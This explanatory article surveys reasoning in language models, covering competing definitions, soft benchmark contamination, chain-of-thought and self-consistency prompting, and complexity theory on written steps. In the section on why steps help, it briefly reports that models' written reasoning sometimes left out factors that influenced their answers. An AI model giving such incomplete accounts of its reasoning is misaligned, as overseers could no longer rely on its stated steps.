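# General reasoning in large language models: how it is elicited, where it breaks, and what it says about future AI progress

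## What does "general reasoning" mean for a language model?

General reasoning is the ability to think carefully, step by step, about unfamiliar problems as well as familiar ones. In artificial intelligence, the term is mostly used in discussing large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large collections of text. Researchers disagree about how far these models reason and how far they reproduce patterns from that text. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "reasoning" to mean different things, and a system can do well on one meaning and badly on another.

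### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one token. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, describes the pass as a short pipeline in which a stack of layers turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token, and the program samples one. The program then adds that token to the text and starts the next pass.

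Suppose the text so far is "Three plus five equals". The last layer gives each token *i* in the vocabulary a score *z_i*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T, the "temperature", is a setting that the user or developer chooses. A low value concentrates the probability on the top few tokens. If training has gone well, "eight" gets most of the probability. The model produces a longer answer by repeating this loop hundreds or thousands of times, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given all the tokens before it.

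A language model's abilities in a single pass differ from its abilities over many passes, when it can use the text it has already written. Most claims about reasoning in language models, including nearly all those below, are about what models can do over many passes.

### Base, chat and reasoning models

Developers build these systems in stages, and the stage matters when interpreting a result. A base model is trained only to predict text. When asked a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, since both are plausible continuations. A chat model (developers often call it an "instruct" model) is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give helpful replies. A reasoning model is trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought, or series of intermediate steps, before its final answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes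 many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. For mathematics and code, the reward often comes from an automatic check of the answer.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes four versions: Base, Instruct, Think, and RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Instruct and Think both go through reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone does not make a reasoning model. Think differs from Instruct in that it learns to write a long chain of thought before answering.

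According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reasoning systems became mainstream after January 2025 and do substantially better on hard mathematics, coding and science. Their performance depends partly on inference compute, the computation they use while answering, so a finished model can become more capable if it computes for longer.

### Competing definitions

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous AI safety writer eggsyntax, defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, and to apply that sort of thinking in novel situations. Eggsyntax took up the subject because whether LLMs can reason this way bears on how soon much more powerful AI might arrive, and concedes in a footnote that the definition is neither complete nor uncontroversial. The essay also notes that other authors use different terms. Some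 write "system II thinking", the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. Others write "planning", which mainly covers the careful steps, while the AI researcher François Chollet writes "intelligence" and mainly means the ability to handle novelty.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, gave a much older account in their Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). It starts from a kind of machine they called a physical symbol system, which combines symbols (physical patterns) into expressions and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. Expressions can stand for objects in the world or for processes that the machine can carry out. Newell and Simon hypothesized that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By general intelligent action they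 meant action with the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system can behave in ways that suit its ends and adapt to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

They also thought that stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates, and that solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. Since no real machine can try every candidate, they saw intelligence as ordering the search so that good candidates come up early.

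The physical symbol system condition is awkward to apply to language models. Newell and Simon thought general-purpose computers were close relatives of physical symbol systems, and every language model runs on such computers, so language models meet the condition trivially. It is much less clear whether they meet it in the sense that interested Newell and Simon, with explicit processes acting on symbols that stand for things. According to Anand and colleagues, classical symbolic programs encode reasoning in formal rules, whereas in a language model it emerges from training on text, and researchers observe it mainly through the model's behavior.

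Chollet, who devised the ARC visual puzzles, defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing to the tasks, according to ARC Prize, which runs a competition on the puzzles. Priors are what the designers built in, experience is the data or practice the system has had, and generalization difficulty is roughly how far the tasks lie from anything in that experience. If two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, provided that neither had more built in. The definition accounts for priors and experience because, as ARC Prize explains, developers can produce skill with unlimited priors or training data, and skill produced this way hides how well the system itself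 generalizes.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that a concept as broad as intelligence reduces to efficiency at learning skills, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The doubt seems reasonable, since someone who learned mathematics slowly but now proves hard theorems is surely reasoning.

A chess program shows how far apart the definitions are. It generates moves, examines the positions that follow, and picks a line of play by careful, explicit steps. That is problem solving as Newell and Simon described it, and chess was one of their own examples. Now change the rules so that knights move like bishops, or give the program a school timetable to arrange. It can do nothing useful until a programmer rewrites the part that generates moves. So it has the careful steps in eggsyntax's definition and lacks the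 ability to use them in novel situations. On Chollet's definition it scores close to zero, because the skill came from its designers. (Newell and Simon would not have called it generally intelligent either. Their claim was that a large enough system of the same kind could be.)

A language model that solves competition problems after training on many worked solutions is harder to judge. It writes careful steps, but whether its reasoning is novel depends on how closely the training examples resembled the problems, and outsiders usually cannot find that out.

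For language models the two-part definition is the most practical one. It leaves the mechanism open, and researchers can test it on behavior alone.

### Generality comes in degrees

Under each of these definitions, general reasoning is a matter of degree. Newell and Simon wrote that intelligence is "not an all-or-none matter" and gave chess as an example. Researchers counted the earliest chess programs as successes if they played legally and with some sign of purpose, and within ten or fifteen years programs were competing with serious amateurs. Language models have followed a similar course. eggsyntax recalls that as recently as 2020, some people in the field argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Almost everyone was also surprised that models trained mainly on English text could translate between languages.

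People are not fully general reasoners either. Seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe has simple rules, yet hardly anyone could play it in their head without long training or a tool to keep track of the board. eggsyntax uses this example to argue that familiar tasks feel like ones any general intelligence should manage, while tasks humans find alien feel as though they shouldn't count. A benchmark designer who relies on that feeling will therefore build in a human standard of what is "basic".

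In the discussion under a follow-up essay, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), eggsyntax tried to break general reasoning into components, starting with deduction (drawing what follows from premises), induction (inferring a rule from cases) and abduction (inferring the likeliest explanation). A general reasoner would do these carefully and with almost no errors in any domain, and would use them to build a self-consistent model of whatever it was studying. A reader replied that humans make many errors and get by because they can tell, somewhat better than chance, when they are probably right. eggsyntax agreed that the criteria are at least partly a matter of degree.

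General reasoning may not fall on a single scale. Anand and colleagues argue that reasoning in language models is a family of behaviors that depend on the model's size, the structure of the task, the outside tools available and how researchers score the answers. If they are right, a model might reason well about code but poorly about time, and researchers would have to judge its generality separately for each kind of reasoning.

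### Why "novel" is hard to pin down

Researchers measure reasoning with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is evidence of reasoning on new problems only if the benchmark's problems were new to the model. They are not new if the training data contained them or close copies of them, which is called contamination.

A problem can be absent from the training data and still be routine, so a stricter test uses problems that are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ from the training data in a way that matters for the task. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of difference: task, length and format. For a model trained only to add three-digit numbers written as numerals, multiplication would be a new task, ten-digit numbers a new length, and numbers spelled out in words a new format.

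With a small model, researchers can make sure that test inputs fall outside the training distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on model-generated short stories, which should contain essentially no typos. The researchers then added typos to a chosen share of the words in the test stories, which let them control how far the inputs departed from the training data. They used this toy setting because true out-of-distribution data is hard to define for a model trained on a large part of the internet. *OODBench* (2026) reports the same difficulty for models that process both images and text, and adds that what counts as out-of-distribution depends on the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data, then fail when the goal or the mode of interaction changes.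 Reviewing the 2024 essay eighteen months later, eggsyntax still knew of no good account of what is in or out of distribution for a language model.

Most leading developers make this worse by not publishing their training data. The Olmo models are an exception. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) announced the release of the full training data along with the models, and the data for Olmo 3 is also open, so outsiders can inspect both datasets.

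In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for "semantic duplicates" of benchmark problems. These are items that are worded differently but pose the same underlying task, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They call training on these duplicates "soft contamination". They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. The search probably undercounted duplicates because it covered so little of the pretraining data. The filters that developers normally use removed few of the duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicate pairs, and all methods together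 removed under 1% of the MBPP pairs.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such duplicates raise scores by training Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step deductions from short narratives. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the half left out of training. On a related set of detective puzzles, accuracy stayed around 28%. The paper calls this pattern "shallow generalization", meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark, including problems it has not seen, without getting better at the wider skill. Training on text that only resembled the benchmark barely changed MuSR accuracy. In a more realistic test, with each duplicated problem appearing four times per 10,000 training examples, three models still gained 10 to 11 percentage points on the unseen half.

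This is good evidence that holding back some problems from a benchmark does not make them novel, but weaker evidence that the gains are shallow. Olmo 3 scores near chance on the detective puzzles, so the puzzles might not have detected a real improvement. In the Python experiment, duplicates of MBPP also raised accuracy on a separate coding benchmark from 55% to 67%. The paper warns against reading the results as a debunking, since they show that benchmark gains are "confounded" but do not show that they are illusory. It also considers the more basic objection that developers may no longer need models to handle unfamiliar problems if they can include every common task in the training data. That might well be enough for a useful product, but it would not be general reasoning in the two-part sense, and a benchmark score alone would not show the difference.

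Because nobody can certify that a problem is new to a large model, researchers test reasoning indirectly, by changing familiar problems in small ways, making them longer, or inventing kinds of problems that are unlikely to closely resemble anything in the training data. Their work bears on three questions. The first is what brings out reasoning in a model, and whether training creates the ability or only uncovers it. The second is what makes reasoning fail. The third is what an improvement in a model's reasoning predicts about its other abilities and about what later models will do.

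## How can a prompt make a model reason, and how much does it add?

A prompt is the text that a model receives before it starts to write. In 2022, researchers found that changing only the prompt could triple or quadruple a large model's score on arithmetic word problems. The prompts worked by getting the model to write out intermediate steps. Later methods vary how the model produces those steps, how many attempts it makes, and whether the model or an ordinary program does the calculating.

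Much of the evidence comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems with about 7,500 for training and 1,300 for testing. A problem of the same type, which Wei, Wang and colleagues used in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), will serve as the example for every method below. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch, and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? (The answer is 9.)

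### Worked examples

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the new question. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the question is how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. In ordinary few-shot prompting, the example includes only that question and its answer, 11. Given an example in this form, a model answered the apple problem with 27.

For few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues included the working in the example answer: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then wrote its own working for the apple problem, subtracting 20 from 23 to get 3, then adding 6 to get 9. The example showed the form an answer should take but didn't involve apples or subtraction.

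They wrote eight such examples by hand and tried them on models of different sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems each model solved. OpenAI made GPT-3, and Google made LaMDA and PaLM.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
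| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The largest PaLM model narrowly beat the previous best result of 55%, which had required training GPT-3 on thousands of problems and adding a second model to check its answers. The smallest models did worse than when they answered at once, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

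Chain-of-thought prompting tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which doesn't quite support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the method helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. The errors they examined suggest that a model needs to be good enough at the individual steps. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, the 62-billion-parameter model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540-billion-parameter model converted the length to 48 inches and got 8.

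Models no longer need to be nearly so large. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mathstral-7B, a 2024 model with about 7 billion parameters, scored 83.8% on GSM8K with no examples in the prompt.

The way the examples were written also mattered in 2022, although on arithmetic, examples with steps nearly always beat examples without them. Three of the researchers separately wrote out the working for the same examples. The largest LaMDA model scored between 14% and 18% on GSM8K with these versions, and 11% with a deliberately terse one. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone, scores ranged from 71% to almost 100% across the three researchers' versions. When the team tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two researchers failed to write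 a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model do the task perfectly. Without that third prompt, they might have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

### "Let's think step by step"

Zero-shot prompting uses no examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a single phrase could replace the worked examples. Their method calls the model twice. The first prompt is the apple problem followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out its working. The second prompt adds that working and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completes it with 9.

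The phrase raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7% for a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Eight examples without steps raised it only to 15.6%, while eight examples with steps raised it to 48.7%. The phrase alone therefore produced most of the gain, though examples with steps produced 8 percentage points more. PaLM, which had no such instruction training, improved by a similar amount with the phrase, from 12.5% to 43.0%.

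The phrase contains no information about how to solve any problem, so the models must have had the relevant skills already. This is good evidence that a model can be much more capable than its answers to an ordinary prompt suggest. It doesn't show where the skills came from, or how far they extend to problems unlike the training data.

Some of the other gains in the same study are harder to interpret because they depend on how the final answer was requested. On the coin task, the model without the phrase scored 12.8% with one wording of the request and 53.8% with another. Adding the phrase raised the score to about 90% with either wording, a gain of 79 points in the first case and 34 in the second. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the phrase raised the score by 42 points with one wording and lowered it by 2 with the other. A model that answers in an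 unexpected form scores badly even if it reasoned well. On GSM8K the wording made little difference, so that result is more reliable.

### Taking a vote

Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and judged 46% of them almost right, apart from a slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step. If the slips vary between attempts, the correct answer should turn up more often than any particular wrong one.

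Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this into a method. They gave the model the usual worked examples but had it write 40 solutions to each problem, choosing tokens partly at random so that the solutions differed. They then took the most common final answer, regardless of the working. For the apple problem, some solutions might subtract first and others add first, and a few might go wrong and produce 3 or 49. If 9 is the most common answer, the method returns 9.

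Voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Kojima and colleagues report that it also raised accuracy with the zero-shot phrase, from 43.0% to 70.1%.

A small calculation shows when to expect such gains. Suppose that a question has only two possible answers, that each attempt is right with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. With five votes, the majority is right if at least three attempts are:

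P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For *p* = 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so voting raises accuracy from 60% to about 68%. For *p* = 0.4, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, so accuracy falls from 40% to about 32%. At 50%, voting doesn't change accuracy. More votes make these changes larger. With 41 votes, accuracy rises from 60% to about 90%, or falls from 40% to about 10%. Voting therefore makes a model more likely to give its most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is right.

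Voting can help at lower accuracy on word problems, because they have many possible wrong answers. Suppose that a model answers the apple problem correctly 40% of the time and otherwise says 27, 3 or 49, each 20% of the time. Two correct votes out of five can be enough to win. If ties are broken at random, five votes raise accuracy from 40% to about 51%, and with many votes the correct answer nearly always wins. Voting helps here because the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. It still hurts if the model makes one particular mistake more often than it answers correctly, for instance because it regularly misreads "used 20" as "bought 20".

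Wang and colleagues report results consistent with this. Voting raised LaMDA's score on GSM8K from 17.1% with a single attempt to 27.7%, as one would expect if its errors were scattered. On the coin task, which has two possible answers, Google's 20-billion-parameter UL2 model was right half the time with or without voting. When asked to join the last letters of four words, UL2 scored zero, and voting did not help because it cannot select an answer that the model never or almost never writes.

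The calculation leaves out how a model's accuracy varies from question to question. On the coin task, LaMDA scored 72.4% with a single attempt and only 73.5% with 40 votes. If each attempt had had a 72% chance of being right on every question, 40 votes would have brought the score above 99%. Presumably the model was nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on others, and voting changes few answers of either kind. Average accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much voting will help.

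Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each solution by the probability the model assigned it. After they adjusted for length, PaLM scored 74.1%, about the same as with equal votes, because it had assigned its solutions nearly equal probabilities. Counting the answers helped identify good solutions in a way these probabilities did not. But 40 attempts take roughly 40 times as much computation as one, and counting works only where answers can match exactly, so it has no obvious equivalent for essays.

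### Smaller questions, searches and programs

Worked examples are less reliable when the new problem is longer than the ones in the prompt. Given examples of joining the last letters of two words, the largest PaLM model was almost perfect on two-word names but got only 63% of four-word names right. Least-to-most prompting, which Denny Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, handles longer problems by splitting them up. The first prompt asks for simpler questions that lead to the answer. For the apples, the model might write, "How many apples were left after lunch?" and "How many were there after the purchase?" The next prompt contains the original problem and the first question, and the model answers 3. That answer goes into the prompt for the second question, and the model answers 9. Each call handles only one small problem, but a bad split at the beginning can make the later answers wrong.

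Tree of thoughts (2023) is useful when the right first step is not obvious. The model proposes several steps and, in response to further prompts, judges how promising each one is. For the apples, it might propose 23 − 20 = 3, 23 + 6 = 29 and 20 + 6 = 26. The first two can lead to the answer, since 3 + 6 and 29 − 20 both equal 9. The third adds the apples used to the apples bought, which doesn't help. A controlling program keeps the promising steps, prompts the model to continue from them, and returns to an earlier step if they don't lead to a solution. This resembles the search that Newell and Simon described, with the model both generating and judging the candidates. The apple problem hardly needs this method, which is limited by how well the model judges unfinished work.

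Both methods need software to build each prompt and pass on the results. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call such software a harness and point out that it can automate prompt engineering. The gains from these methods are harder to interpret because making many calls uses much more computation than generating a single answer. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, accept that extra calls can help, but note that simple techniques have sometimes done as well as elaborate ones in careful comparisons.

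In program-aided prompting, the worked examples show problems translated into short programs. For the apples problem, the model writes a line of Python such as `23 - 20 + 6`, and a Python interpreter runs it and returns 9. The model still has to work out that lunch removes apples and a purchase adds them, but it no longer has to do the arithmetic.

Sprague and colleagues used this division of labor to test which part of a problem benefits from written steps. They had models write a formal plan for mathematics and logic problems, which for GSM8K was a Python program. Then either the model answered at once from the plan, the model worked through the plan in writing, or an outside program executed it. In many cases, having a plan and answering at once gave only a small part of the benefit. Working through the plan gave much more, and the outside program did better still in most of the comparisons,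 even though a GSM8K program that failed to run counted as a wrong answer. The models were thus using written steps to do, less reliably, what ordinary software already does well. But software can do this only after someone or something has stated the problem formally.

### Which tasks benefit?

Sprague and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to write out its steps, helped mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared these prompts with prompts for a direct answer, with 1,218 comparisons in all. Average scores rose by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those that a program could solve by following rules), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

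Because published results might give a distorted picture, *To CoT or not to CoT?* also tested 14 models on 20 sets of problems. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. Scores on questions about common sense, language and reading comprehension improved little or not at all. One of these questions, which takes some thought but no calculation, asks where on a river you could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day (presumably at a waterfall).

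Their most striking evidence comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, where as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. This is a rough way to identify mathematics, and because the sign could appear in the response alone, it partly reflects how the model answered. Still, the result explains why a broad benchmark can show a gain that comes almost entirely from a few subjects.

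Earlier experiments had similar results. Kojima and colleagues found no gain on common-sense questions, and on one set of them the zero-shot phrase lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. But prompting did help some models with tasks that require several steps in ordinary language. Sprague and colleagues found significant gains for 10 of their 14 models on StrategyQA and for 6 on MuSR, the set of short narratives that Spiesberger and colleagues later used to study contamination. Sprague and colleagues tested only prompting, and suggested that models with more training in chain of thought might benefit on a wider range of tasks.

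Prompts do get models to work carefully step by step, but the measured benefit is concentrated in problems whose steps follow settled rules. This benefit is weaker evidence about general reasoning on open-ended problems, which have no such rules.

### Why the prompts now add less

The original prompts were necessary because models tended to answer immediately. Developers have since trained models on many worked solutions, and many chat models now write out their steps when given a mathematics problem. Reasoning models do so at length because of their training. In these cases, the model would work step by step without being told to.

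The effect of writing out steps is different from the effect of a prompt that asks for them. Sprague and colleagues measured the effect of the steps by comparing them with answers that models were told to give immediately. The steps still helped greatly on mathematics in 2024. Measuring the effect of the prompt requires comparing it with no instruction about how to answer, as Pushkin and colleagues did on GSM8K with three models from 2024.

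| Model | Problem alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Best score with examples from GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Mathstral, which Mistral tuned for mathematics, lost almost 10 points when the prompt included the standard worked examples. Qwen lost 1 point in its best few-shot test and more in most of the others. (The paper's text gives Qwen's best few-shot score as 83.4%, but its full table includes the higher score used here.) Llama, a general-purpose model, still gained about 13 points from examples.

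Pushkin and colleagues explain the losses as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples show the model that it should write steps, but they also push it to copy somebody else's style and format. A further test supports this explanation: when the examples were solutions that Mathstral had written itself, it scored up to 83.6%, practically the same as with no examples. The style of the human-written solutions therefore apparently caused the losses, although the experiment doesn't show which feature of the style was responsible.

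Llama has a weaker habit of writing steps. On a problem about mixing drinks, which the researchers picked to bring out the difference, it started with a wrong answer, reached the right one partway through its working, and then went back to the wrong one. Asking such a model to think first still helps a good deal.

The other two models gained little partly because they had little room to improve. "Let's think step by step" added 2.3 points for both Mathstral and Qwen, compared with 30 for GPT-3 in 2022. But Qwen got only 11.4% of the problems wrong without the phrase, and adding it removed about a fifth of those errors, compared with about a third for GPT-3 and more than two-fifths for Llama. Measured by the share of errors removed, the phrase has lost less of its value since 2022 than the raw scores suggest.

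These models are small and two years old, and GSM8K is a single benchmark of fairly easy problems, so the study can't show how today's strongest models respond. But it gives a good reason to distrust few-shot scores as a baseline. If standard examples lower a model's score, a report that relies on them will understate the model's ability and exaggerate the benefit of any new method it compares with them. The way answers are marked can distort results even more. With one example in the prompt, Qwen's score for the same solutions was 3.0% when a program looked for answers in GSM8K's own format and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final number.

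A chain-of-thought prompt can still make a large difference to newer models on harder tasks. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao et al., 2026) tested 13 models on written descriptions of household scenes, comparing prompts for a direct answer with prompts for step-by-step reasoning. Some tasks required a change of viewpoint, such as working out where an object lies relative to someone who has turned around. On these tasks in English, the reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% and Qwen3.5-Flash's by 23.8 points. It lowered the scores of two older models, GPT-4o by 4.4 points and Gemini-2.5-Flash by 14.8.

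The same prompt could help a model on one task and hurt it on another. Qwen3.5-Flash lost 19.6 points when it had to produce a map of the scene in a strict data format. Pan and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 models produced valid output less often when they reasoned first. In the worst case, Mistral-7B's share of valid output fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. They suggest that for the openly available models, the written reasoning used up tokens needed for the formatted answer.

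Like Sprague and colleagues, Pan and colleagues compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers, so their gains don't show that asking for steps improves on a model's default response. They also left out the built-in reasoning modes that many current models offer.

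## Why do written steps help, and do they show how the answer was reached?

Researchers have two main explanations for why writing out steps improves a model's answers. The computational explanation is that each written token gives the network another pass, which can build on the results of earlier ones. The statistical explanation is that steps connect facts that rarely appear together in the training data. Both have good support, and they probably apply to different problems. Neither implies that the steps fully or accurately describe how the model reached its answer, and in several experiments models left out something that had influenced their answers.

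### Tracking a ball under five cups

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer processes every position in the text at once. At each position, a layer can use what the layer below computed there and at earlier positions. One pass through the layers can therefore do a huge number of calculations in parallel but far fewer in sequence, because a calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer, and the number of layers is fixed.

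Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 4, then 1 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 5, and finally 2 and 3. The ball moves to position 4 and then to 1, stays there during the third swap, moves to 5, and stays there during the last. The fourth swap moves the ball only because it was in position 1 by then, so anyone following the ball has to take the swaps in order.

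A model that answers at once has to do all of this within its layers. If it instead writes the ball's position after each swap ("4, 1, 1, 5, 5"), it only has to work out each new position from the last one it wrote and the next swap on the list. The written number carries a result from the top layer of one pass to the bottom layer of the next, so the model can do more consecutive calculations as the text gets longer.

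A network can also take a shortcut that needs no writing. Without knowing where the ball is, it can combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and repeat until one result is left. This takes 6 rounds for 64 swaps and 10 for about 1,000, so a deep network might handle quite a long list in one pass if training found this method. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list would still need more rounds than the network can do in one pass.

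### What steps add in theory

Most computer scientists think that no method can track the ball in a fixed number of rounds however long the list is, though nobody has proved it. They usually express this as the belief that a class of problems called NC¹ contains some that another class, TC⁰, does not. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of simpler gates can solve when the number of rounds can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as it does in the pairing method.

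The cup game matters here because one of the hardest problems in NC¹ asks whether a list of rearrangements of five objects leaves every object where it started. A network that could track one ball could answer this with five runs, one for each starting position. (The proof needs five cups, so it doesn't cover the usual street version with three.)

Earlier work had shown that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much computational power different numbers of written steps add for an input of length *n*.

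| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the five positions of the ball |
| Up to a power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

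Polynomial time means that the running time also grows no faster than some power of *n*, which is the standard definition of efficiently solvable. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the network's numerical precision increases slowly with the length of the text. To show what steps make possible, they also assume an idealized form of attention (how one position draws on others) and a small change to the standard design. They note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

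Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result in a different way. They proved that a transformer of fixed depth and precision can use *T* written steps to imitate any circuit with *T* gates. Each token is the output of one gate, and the next pass looks up the earlier outputs it needs to compute the next one. Their proof allows a different network for each input length. The result also helps explain why a logarithmic number of steps adds so little. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, have only 1,024 possible sequences, and a wide enough circuit can check them all at once without writing anything.

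Li and colleagues then trained small transformers to combine long lists of rearrangements of five objects. The networks solved the task well when they wrote out steps. Without steps, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Because training on steps also gives networks more information to learn from, the researchers trained other networks with the same intermediate results as labels but made them answer without writing anything. These networks could not solve the task well either, so the extra information can't explain the gain.

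Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved comparable results for two tasks from school mathematics: evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a set of linear equations. Both tasks used whole numbers that wrap around at a prime, as hours do on a clock. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can answer long problems of either kind directly unless its width grows faster than any power of the problem's length. But a five-layer transformer can write out a full solution to any of the arithmetic problems, and a four-layer one can do the same for the equations. In their experiments, direct answers were mostly less than 60% accurate. Networks trained on enough worked solutions learned to write correct ones, including for problems longer than those in training.

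It is easy to conclude too much from these theorems. The negative ones hold for any training method, but they concern problems of unlimited length and give no useful estimate of how long a list must be before a particular model fails. The positive ones show that a network with suitable parameters exists, but training may never find it. The networks in the experiments did learn, but each had a single task and a large supply of solutions in exactly the right format, which is very different from how a chatbot learns.

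The theory can't explain every gain from written steps either. The cafeteria apple problem takes one subtraction and one addition, and a large network surely has enough layers to do both without writing out steps. Yet in 2022, large models often got such problems wrong when they answered immediately.

### Joining facts that rarely appear together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) attribute the benefit of written steps to what the training data contains. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia article on France names the capital, and an article on Paris describes the climate, but few pages do both. A model trained on such pages has little direct evidence linking "France's capital" to a climate. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can make two easy predictions instead of one hard one.

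In terms of probability, suppose that A affects C only through B. Then:

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

Suppose that after heavy rain in the hills, a river is high 90% of the time. A nearby road closes 80% of the time when the river is high and 10% of the time when it isn't. The chance of a closed road after heavy rain is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. A model trained on reports linking rain to the river and the river to the road, but none linking rain to the road, can get to 73% by first working out how likely the river is to be high. If it answers directly, it may give the road's overall closure rate instead, which might be 20%.

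Prystawski and colleagues tested this with small transformers trained from scratch on artificial worlds. Each world had 100 two-valued variables, some of which influenced others. In the main condition, each training example included only a cluster of closely connected variables, and certain strongly related pairs never appeared together. The researchers then gave the model the value of one variable in such a pair and measured how well it estimated the probability of the other.

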